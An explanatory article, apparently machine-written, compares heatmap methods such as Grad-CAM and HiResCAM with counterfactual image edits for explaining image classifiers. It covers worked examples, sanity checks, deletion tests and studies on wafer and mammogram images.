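# Heatmaps and counterfactual edits as explanations of image classifiers

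## What a heatmap and an edited image each claim to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a large set of labelled pictures. The trained network can be very accurate, but its output doesn't include reasons, so researchers have built methods for explaining individual decisions after training. A *heatmap*, or saliency map, overlays the image with colours that show how important each region is to the classifier's output. A *counterfactual image* is an edited version of the picture that shows what change would alter that output.

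Heatmaps and edited images are easiest to compare on classes that differ very little. The yellow-billed cuckoo and the black-billed cuckoo are North American birds with overlapping ranges, both brown above and white below. The yellow-billed cuckoo has yellow on its lower beak and a yellow ring around the eye, while the black-billed cuckoo has a black beak and a red eye ring. Beak colour is an *attribute*, a property of the pictured thing that a person can name. It is *fine-grained* because it is a small detail that separates two similar classes. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of the two cuckoos separates them only by beak colour. In practice nobody would know this in advance, so an explanation ought to reveal it.

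### From pixels to a decision

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) give the example of an 800 by 600 pixel image with three colour channels, which consists of 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255. The simple classifier in the slides computes a score for each class by multiplying every number by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. For a toy image of four pixels with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and cat weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, the products sum to −97.9, and a constant of 1.1 brings the cat score to −96.8. A raw class score like this is called a *logit*. It has no fixed scale and can be negative.

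A weighted sum of raw pixels is poor at recognising cuckoos, because nearly every pixel changes when the camera moves. Deep networks put many layers between the pixels and the final sum. In a convolutional network, which *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) introduces for radiologists, each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern is present at each place. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger and more specific patterns. The grid also gets coarser as the features become more selective (Karjauv, 2026, *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels often ends as a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, with hundreds or thousands of numbers in each cell, one per feature map. Vision transformers,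 the main alternative, cut the image into patches and carry one list of numbers per patch, which gives a similar grid.

Many classifiers then average the grid over all its cells and feed the average into a linear layer like the one in the toy example. Write $h_i$ for the list of channel values in cell $i$, $N$ for the number of cells, and $\theta_k$ and $b_k$ for the weights and the constant of class $k$. The logit of class $k$ is

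$$z_k = \theta_k^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\theta_k^\top h_i + b_k\big).$$

The right-hand side is an average of local scores, one per cell. Karjauv builds on this identity. It is a good reason to think heatmaps are possible, because the evidence for a class in such a network can be roughly located. The location is only rough because the cells are not independent. Filters overlap, and a transformer's patches exchange information across the whole image, so a cell over the branch may carry information about the beak. A small beak also has little weight in the average, only 1/49 if it fills one cell of 49.

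The last step turns logits into probabilities. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which for the two cuckoos comes to

$$p_{\text{yellow}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yellow}}-z_{\text{black}})}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give the yellow-billed species a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 13 and 11. Images with equal logits form the *decision boundary*, where the probability is one half. An edit that moves an image across the boundary changes the class the classifier assigns, which is called a *flip*.

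The same shift in logits can look large or trivial as a probability. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73; widening it from 4 to 5 moves it from 0.982 to 0.993. Explanation methods often work with logits instead, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) does. (That paper introduced StylEx, a method that edits images one attribute at a time.)

### Three questions about one beak

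A classifier might give a photograph of a yellow-billed cuckoo a probability of 0.88 for that species. A heatmap of that decision would show a bright patch on the beak and little elsewhere. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known heatmap methods, would produce it by weighting the network's feature maps by the gradient of a class score. A counterfactual image would show the same scene with only the beak changed, to black, alongside the new probability, which would be 0.12 if the logit gap went from +2 to −2.

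Someone looking at these pictures might want to know where in the image the evidence lies, or which property at that place matters, such as the beak's colour, length, curve or gloss. Or they might want to know how the score would change, and by how much, if that property changed. A *decision feature* is a property whose change alters the output. In the example, beak colour is a decision feature and beak length is not.

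A heatmap is meant to show where in an image the classifier's evidence lies. A bright patch on a bird's beak could look the same whether the classifier relied on the beak's length or on some other property of it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of those parts was decisive. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) has an even plainer example, in which a classifier for big noses and a classifier for pointy noses produce heatmaps that highlight the same place, because the evidence for both is on the nose.

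Heatmaps can reflect how the score responds to changes in the image. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*, point out that gradient methods derive a feature's importance from the effect that changing it has on the output. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how far the score drops. But the change is either a tiny numerical one or a grey patch, and the viewer sees only the resulting brightness. A grey patch over the beak removes its colour, length and curve together, so the brightness there doesn't show which of them affected the score.

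The question "where is the evidence?" also leaves open what the evidence is for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has no consensus on the purpose of these maps, and it separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". In the cuckoo example, a brown back and a white belly may raise both logits equally, since both species have them. A map of the yellow-billed logit alone could then highlight most of the bird, while a map of the gap between the two logits would highlight only the beak. Both maps would be correct, but a viewer who did not know which one they were seeing could easily misread it.

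A counterfactual image is meant to show which property matters and how the score responds when that property changes. *Explaining in Style* defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that, had the input been $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$, the output would have been $\tilde{y}$ instead of $y$, where the difference between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ is easy to explain. In the paper's example, the classifier's probability that an image shows a cat would fall by 10% if the cat's pupils were larger.

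The condition that the difference be easy to explain does a lot of work here. A photograph of some other, black-billed cuckoo would flip the classifier too, but the bird, the pose and the background would all have changed at once, and the viewer would learn nothing about the beak. At the other extreme is an *adversarial change*, which alters the output without changing anything meaningful to a person, for instance through a faint pattern of pixel values. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search for a counterfactual as

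$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x})<0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here $f$ is a score that is positive for the original class (for the cuckoo, the logit gap), $d$ measures how far the edited image is from the original, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. Minimising $d$ keeps the edit small, the condition on $f$ ensures that the prediction flips, and the restriction to $\mathcal{M}$ excludes pictures that no camera would produce.

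Bender and colleagues think this recipe is too narrow. The smallest realistic change that flips a classifier may be adversarial because it exploits a local quirk in the scores, or it may be a faint mixture of unrelated changes. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they would rather change the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone. A flip is also not always necessary. An edit that lowers the cuckoo score from 0.88 to 0.60 still identifies a feature the classifier uses and shows how strongly the score responds to it.

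Comparing the edited image with the original shows where the change was made, so in a good case one edit answers all three questions, but only for that change. If the classifier also used the eye ring, the black-beaked cuckoo would be a correct but incomplete explanation, which is why Bender and colleagues ask for several different counterfactuals per image. A heatmap has the advantage of scoring every region at once.

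### Explaining the classifier or explaining the bird

Now suppose that most of the yellow-billed cuckoos in the training photographs sat among green leaves, while most of the black-billed ones sat on bare twigs. A classifier could separate the two species quite well by the leaves. Leaves would then be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. A heatmap of this classifier should highlight the leaves. A counterfactual image should remove them, keep the bird unchanged, and lower the predicted probability that it is yellow-billed. Both would be right about the classifier, though an ornithologist would find it absurd to identify the bird by the leaves.

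If a classifier identified birds by the surrounding leaves, a heatmap that marked the leaves and an edit that changed them would both be right, because they describe the classifier. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the classifier uses, so a heatmap that marked the beak would not be faithful here, however sensible it looked. Lang and Mosseri (2022) write in *Introducing StylEx* that their method "explains a classifier, not reality." This also applies to the edited bird. Repainting a yellow-billed cuckoo's beak does not turn it into a black-billed cuckoo, and it still has its yellow eye ring. The new score of 0.12 describes the classifier's output and does not establish what an expert would call the bird.

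Bender and colleagues consider a rough-looking edit that exposes a classifier's dependence on the background more useful than a beautiful one that hides it.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats dependence on the classifier as a weakness, because the edits then inherit its biases and its sensitivity to shortcuts. Its method instead compares two sets of medical images, such as scans of healthy people and of patients, without using a classifier. It learns which factors of variation the sets share and which belong to only one set, then edits an image by swapping the factors that are not shared. This seems sensible for someone who wants to know how the patients' scans differ from the healthy ones, but it is unsuitable for checking whether a classifier relies on the leaves, because the purpose of that check is to find the classifier's bias.

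### Generators and what it means to move along a direction

A person could repaint the beak by hand, but would first have to suspect that the beak matters. To search for edits automatically, most methods use a second model, a *generator*, which turns an internal code (a list of numbers) into an image. One common kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which the generator is trained against another network that learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator until its images are hard to tell from the photographs.

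Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, write the generator as a function $g$ from codes $z$ to images. A code might have 512 entries, so each code is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, the generator's internal space. Points that lie close together usually give similar pictures, and a slow walk from one point to another gives a picture that changes gradually. For a yes-or-no attribute, they assume that a flat boundary divides the space, with codes for pictures that have the attribute on one side and codes for pictures that lack it on the other. Let $n$ be the arrow of length 1 that stands perpendicular to this boundary. It is a *feature direction*, a direction along which one property of the image changes, and the edit is

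$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n.$$

The position of a code $z$ relative to the boundary is $n^\top z$, and since $n$ has length 1, the edit raises it by $\alpha$. In a two-dimensional toy space, suppose $n=(0.6,\,0.8)$ points from black beaks to yellow ones. The code $z=(0.5,\,-1.0)$ has position $0.3-0.8=-0.5$, on the black side. Adding $1.5n$ gives $(1.4,\,0.2)$, whose position is $+1.0$, and the generator now draws a yellow beak. The generator's boundary is separate from the classifier's decision boundary, so we have to pass the new picture to the classifier to see whether the edit crosses that one too.

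Directions for different attributes can overlap. If the direction for a yellow eye ring is $m=(1,\,0)$, then $n^\top m=0.6$, and the same step of 1.5 along $n$ also moves the code by 0.9 towards a yellow eye ring. This is an *entangled edit*, in which several attributes change and the cause of the new score is unclear. It is to be expected with cuckoos, because yellow beaks and yellow eye rings occur together in the generator's training photographs. Shen and colleagues give the example of age and eyeglasses in faces. They subtract the overlap and move along $n-(n^\top m)\,m$, which in the toy case is $(0,\,0.8)$. A step along this new direction still makes the beak yellower but leaves the eye ring unchanged, provided that the two directions do capture the two attributes.

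All of this works on images the generator has produced. Editing a real photograph requires a code that reproduces it, and Shen and colleagues describe two ways to find one. The first adjusts a code step by step until the generator's image matches the photograph, and the second trains an additional network, an encoder, to map photographs to codes. The match is rarely perfect, so the edited cuckoo's score is best compared with the score of the generator's unedited copy. Some of the difference from the original photograph's score may come from the copying.

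## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap and how well the map follows the classifier

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) extends CAM, an older method that works only for networks that average their last grid of features and pass the averages to one linear layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) set out to make heatmaps for any convolutional network without changing or retraining it. They take the map from the last convolutional layer, where the features are specific enough to be associated with a class but still have positions in the image.

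### From gradients to a picture

Grad-CAM explains one class at a time. Call the class $c$ and its logit $y^c$. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, or channels, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$. After running the image through the network, the computer works backwards from the logit to the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, which is the rate at which the logit would rise if that one value rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ cells gives the channel a single weight:

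$$\alpha^c_k = \Big(\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\Big/ Z.$$

The map is the sum of the channels, each multiplied by its weight, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than that class and located objects less well. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and displays them as colours.

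In VGG-16, one of the networks in the original experiments, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. A typical ResNet, a later and very common design, has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and may contain a cuckoo's whole beak. Interpolation makes the enlarged map look smooth, but its rounded outlines contain no information about shapes smaller than a cell. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are much worse at separating one class from another.

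To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones along the way. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM. It looks much sharper, showing a cat's stripes where Grad-CAM shows a blob, but the sharpness has a drawback, discussed below.

Because of the rescaling, the map also doesn't show how probable the classifier finds the class. In one demonstration, an adversarial change to a photograph of a dog and a cat makes VGG-16 classify it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, falls from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlights the dog. The Grad-CAM paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair if the aim is to find dogs. It is less reassuring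 as an explanation of the decision, because a viewer who saw only the map couldn't tell that the probability of "boxer" was almost zero.

### Negating the gradient

The same paper proposes what it calls counterfactual explanations. The only change is a minus sign in the weight:

$$\alpha^c_{k,\text{neg}} = -\alpha^c_k.$$

Negating the gradients flips the sign of the weighted sum, so ReLU keeps the cells it previously set to zero, and the map marks the regions that lower the class's score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the negated map for "cat" may well mark the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues say that removing the concepts in the marked regions would make the network more confident in the class.

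These maps are still heatmaps, not counterfactual images. The method doesn't remove anything from the photograph or compute a new score, so the statement about removal is a prediction that would need testing.

### Two classifiers with one map

A small example shows what a Grad-CAM map leaves out. A network's last grid has 2 by 2 cells and two channels, one that responds to red things and one that responds to curved things. The image contains a red, curved beak, so both channels hold 3 in the same cell and 0 in the other three. The score is a weighted sum of the channel averages, as in the networks described earlier. Classifier P gives the red channel a weight of 4 and the curved channel a weight of 0, and classifier Q swaps these weights.

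Each channel's average is 3/4, so both classifiers give the image a score of 4 × 3/4 = 3. Raising any one cell of the red channel by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/4 and P's score by 1, so P's Grad-CAM weights are 1 for red and 0 for curved. Q's weights are 0 for red and 1 for curved.

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on red and curved | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Score of the image | 3 | 3 |
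| Grad-CAM weights | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Map value in the beak's cell | 3 | 3 |
| Map value in the other cells | 0 | 0 |
| Score after removing red | 0 | 3 |
| Score after removing curved | 3 | 0 |

The two maps are identical, but P's score depends only on the colour and Q's only on the curve. Removing red lowers P's score from 3 to 0 and leaves Q's at 3.

The sum over $k$ discards the information about which channel each term came from. In the beak's cell, P's two terms are 3 and 0, and Q's are 0 and 3, so both add up to 3. Someone with access to the network could print the terms separately, but a real network has hundreds of channels, and none of them has a name like "red". Text-labelled heatmaps, which the next section describes, are meant to supply such names.

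For a network of this kind, the map shows exactly where the score comes from, and its four cells add up to the score of 3, so the example doesn't depend on a poor approximation. A grey patch over the beak would reduce both scores to 0, but an edit that changed only the colour would distinguish the two classifiers. The negated maps would also be identical for P and Q, with weights of −4 in place of 4.

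### Randomising the classifier

Grad-CAM can miss a difference between two classifiers that use the same part of an image. A more basic worry is that a heatmap method might not depend on the classifier at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers in stages, from the output down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

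Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed even after random numbers had replaced every weight, so the fine detail that makes Guided Grad-CAM attractive comes largely from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier, and the two look very similar.

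Two further methods gave mixed results. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, so people judging by eye would have accepted them, but the plus and minus signs were no longer related to those in the original maps.

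Grad-CAM did not pass clearly on every measure. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, its maps for Inception v3 stayed close to the originals throughout the test, in the same cluster as the two methods that failed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of these checks depends on the images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may also respond mostly to the digit, and a correct map would then highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. To avoid this, they built tasks including one that combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the first determine the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one. The method passes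 the check on tasks like this, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change after randomization, because a method can score better by being noisier. Pure noise does very well on that measure, since the noise in one map is independent of the noise in the next. SSIM has the covariance of the two maps in its numerator, and the covariance of independent noise is zero.

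Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, which has connections that skip past individual layers, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would be wrong. They also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients on that test, the reverse of the randomisation result.

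None of these critics disputes that a heatmap must depend on the classifier. A method that gives the same map for every network can't explain any of them, and the 2018 checks are an easy way to flag methods that may do this. But passing the checks shows little more than that the learned weights have some effect on the map. For example, Grad-CAM's map would change if P's weights were random, yet it stays the same when Q replaces P.

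A more demanding check is to compare two trained classifiers that rely on different parts of the image. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, does this on a small scale with photographs of cats and cars. One network learned from the ordinary photographs, and the other from copies in which every car picture had a white square, 5 pixels wide, in its top-left corner. The Grad-CAM map followed the classifier in this test. On test images with the square, the map's brightest point fell inside the square 100% of the time for the second network and never for the first.

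In the same experiment, the second network's map still peaked in the empty corner on 92% of test images *without* the square. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because it shows that the network depends on the corner even when the square is absent. That is useful to someone who suspects a shortcut, but a bright patch over an empty corner is confusing to someone who wants to know why a particular car got its score.

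### When averaging the gradients misplaces the evidence

Grad-CAM can also highlight a place that the network ignores, because the formula for $\alpha^c_k$ averages each channel's gradient over all cells. This loses nothing in a network that averages its last grid, since a channel's gradient is then the same in every cell. Other networks feed the grid into a fully connected layer that has a separate weight for every cell. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that the average in these networks can be very different from the gradient in a particular cell.

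Suppose there is one channel with two cells, both holding the value 2, and the final layer gives the first cell a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. The score is 4, and all of it comes from the first cell. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM assigns 2 to each cell and colours them equally. HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

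$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example this gives 4 and 0, which is correct.

If a network has a single fully connected layer after the last convolution, the gradient is that layer's weight. The products in the formula are therefore the terms that the network adds, along with a constant, to get the score, so a cell is positive in the map if and only if it raises the score.

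To measure how far Grad-CAM departs from this in practice, Draelos and Carin modified two standard networks to end in one fully connected layer without averaging, and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the cells' true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. Birds had among the largest distances, at 2.76 in one network and 2.69 in the other. HiResCAM's distance is 0 by construction, so these numbers measure Grad-CAM's error rather than compare the two methods.

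Grad-CAM's maps still looked better. Paid raters who compared 250 pairs of maps mostly found them bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, and they overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object must not count as evidence that an explanation is correct. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, for example, a faithful map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. Their conclusion applies to much of the heatmap literature, including the original Grad-CAM paper, which relied heavily on testing whether the map located the object.

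HiResCAM matters less in current practice than the paper's title suggests. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet average each channel over their last grid, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last layer. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to follow the classifier there. HiResCAM also sums over the channels, as Grad-CAM does, and so gives P and Q the same map.

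### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask something closer to what an edited image answers. Given the importance scores for one input, can a user infer how the output would respond if one feature changed? Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

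$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X).$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline, such as a black image or the training set. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among features.

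Even for a model with a single feature, a score that satisfies completeness does not show whether the output is rising or falling at the input of interest. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at that input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and two models both output 0 there and 1 at the input of interest. Both get a score of 1, even if one model's output is rising at that input and the other's is falling. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

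The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with many different behaviours further away, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether a model's output rises or falls with the feature, or whether the model is sensitive to it. This result covers the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for any particular trained network, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets, including image data.

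As stated, this result doesn't cover Grad-CAM. A finished Grad-CAM map isn't complete, because ReLU drops the negative values, the rescaling changes the total, and there is no baseline. The unscaled map in the P and Q example does add up to the score, but only because everything after the last grid is linear there, and most methods describe linear models correctly. Plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues treat separately, give the right answer for infinitesimally small changes but become unreliable for larger ones. Grad-CAM averages its gradients and multiplies them by the channel values, so it lacks even that limited guarantee.

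A method is therefore not shown to be reliable just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which in its experiments could outperform far more elaborate scoring methods. For images, that means covering, removing or editing part of the image and looking at the new output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features vary together, as yellow beaks and yellow eye rings do, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model, and free of ties. In its example of a lending model retrained 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP ranks income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. Likewise, one cuckoo classifier might rely on the beak and an equally accurate one on the eye ring,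 and their heatmaps should then differ. So a disagreement between two maps doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

### Removing the pixels that a map marks

One way to test a heatmap is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier's score falls. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues ran a version of this test, masking patches of 2,510 photographs and comparing the resulting score changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the randomisation checks two years later, had the highest correlation, at 0.261. Grad-CAM did better than most of its rivals, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak for predicting how removing part of an image would change the score.

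A more common version today is the *deletion test*. A program removes pixels a few per cent at a time, starting with the brightest on the map, and plots the probability of the predicted class. The area under this curve is small if the probability drops early, so a smaller area means a more faithful map.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran this test on classifiers of semiconductor wafers. Each image is a 64-by-64-pixel map of the defective chips on a wafer, and the classifier has to recognise one of nine patterns, such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster in the centre. Two of their convolutional networks, a ResNet18 with an added attention module and a DenseNet121, both had a balanced accuracy (the average over the nine classes) of 0.901.

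The ResNet's and DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had little in common. The ResNet's maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect, while the DenseNet's usually had a blob in the lower left or lower right. Neither set of maps traced the defects. The average rank correlation between map and defective pixels was 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet, both indistinguishable from zero.

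The deletion test counts against one possible explanation of this result, that the networks had learned something other than the defects and the maps might be faithful to it. Jia and colleagues also applied RISE, which treats the network as a black box. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the probability stays high. They also included two transformers. Swin-Tiny keeps a spatial grid, which allows Grad-CAM. For ViT-Tiny they used Attention Rollout, a map of how information flows between patches. The first column of the table averages three training runs, and the other columns come from one.

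| Network and its usual map | Deletion area, usual map, pixels set to zero | Deletion area, RISE, pixels set to zero | Deletion area, usual map, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

When pixels were removed in the order RISE ranked them, the probability collapsed after a few pixels in all four networks. So the predictions depended on small regions that the Grad-CAM maps did not highlight. For one wafer with a central defect, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map was brightest in the lower left, while a map made by covering one patch at a time was brightest in the centre. RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because its masks also set pixels to zero, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

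The small grid is probably part of the explanation. Jia and colleagues note that Swin-Tiny's final grid has only 2 by 2 cells for images this small, and standard versions of the two convolutional networks shrink the image by the same factor of 32. A map with four cells can locate a defect only to about a quarter of the image, so it cannot trace a scratch. Each cell also draws on most of the wafer, so even the exact account HiResCAM guarantees of how the cells contribute to the score need not correspond to the pixels underneath them.

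In the last column of the table, the program blurred the top-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero, and ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third while the ResNet came first. Zero is a natural choice for wafers, where it stands for empty background, and blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it to recognise. Still, the ranking depends partly on the choice of filler and not only on the heatmap method, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

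Grad-CAM did better on a second dataset of ordinary colour photographs of manufactured parts, at 256 by 256 pixels and with networks already trained on ImageNet. It beat RISE in the deletion test for the ResNet (0.413 against 0.886), the DenseNet (0.671 against 0.938) and Swin-Tiny (0.509 against 0.709), though these results come from a single training run. I think the two datasets together show that Grad-CAM can fail completely without any drop in accuracy, so one has to test for this failure on the specific images and network being used.

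### Mammograms, with controls

When a heatmap misses the object, the heatmap may be wrong about the classifier, or the classifier may not be using the object. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) included controls to distinguish these two cases. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, and Jaheen wanted to know whether heatmaps are worse for patients with dense breasts. The study used 1,345 mammogram views with cancers that radiologists had outlined, and three convolutional networks trained to tell malignant from benign lesions. Each Grad-CAM cell covered about 6 mm of tissue.

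The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in 58% of the views of non-dense breasts and 44% of the views of dense ones. Both rates are far above chance, since the median lesion took up 1.3% of the breast. Chance doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because a randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts.

Much of the gap came from differences in the type of cancer. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the lesions were calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, compared with 31.8% in other breasts, and all the methods did worse on calcifications than on solid lumps. Jaheen also measured the ratio of the map's brightness on the lesion to its brightness on the rest of the breast. Grad-CAM's ratio was 45% lower in dense breasts, and adjusting for lesion type, size and similar factors removed 81% of the difference.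 The adjusted gap in hits was 7.6 per 100 cancers, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The adjustment may go too far, because density affects which cancers radiologists find. A more cautious adjustment left well over half of the difference in the brightness ratio.

For the removal test, Jaheen replaced between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, which avoids the artificial black patches that zero-filling creates. Removing the pixels that were brightest on the heatmap first lowered the malignancy score more than removing the dimmest first in 94% to 99% of the views, depending on the method. The maps therefore carried information about the classifiers. The test is lenient, though, because a map's pixel order only has to do better than the reverse order.

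Two controls tested where the gap came from. Grad-CAM maps of networks with random weights showed no difference between dense and non-dense breasts, so the gap depended on what the networks had learned. A simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier also did worse in dense breasts, which means that lesions stand out less there. Grad-CAM's gap was about twice as large as the filter's, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

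In the most informative control, which didn't use heatmaps, Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the malignancy score with the fall after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the lesion when the breast was dense, both before and after the adjustment for case mix. Some of the maps that missed a cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the classifier was using something else in the image.

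## Which fine-grained attributes a heatmap can locate

A heatmap can show exactly how much each place in the image contributed to the classifier's score and still leave out the attribute that decided that score, as the identical maps of classifiers P and Q did. How much it leaves out depends on the kind of attribute. The table assumes a heatmap that is perfectly faithful in this sense.

| Kind of attribute | Example | What a perfectly faithful map would identify |
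|---|---|---|
| A part that is present | A crest | The place, and usually the attribute |
| A property of a part | Beak colour, as opposed to beak shape | Only the place |
| A size or proportion | Eye size | At most the place |
| A texture spread over the body | The pattern of tree bark | Only the place, as a broad area |
| A property of the whole image | Lighting | Neither |
| An absence | A missing wing spot | Usually neither, sometimes the place |

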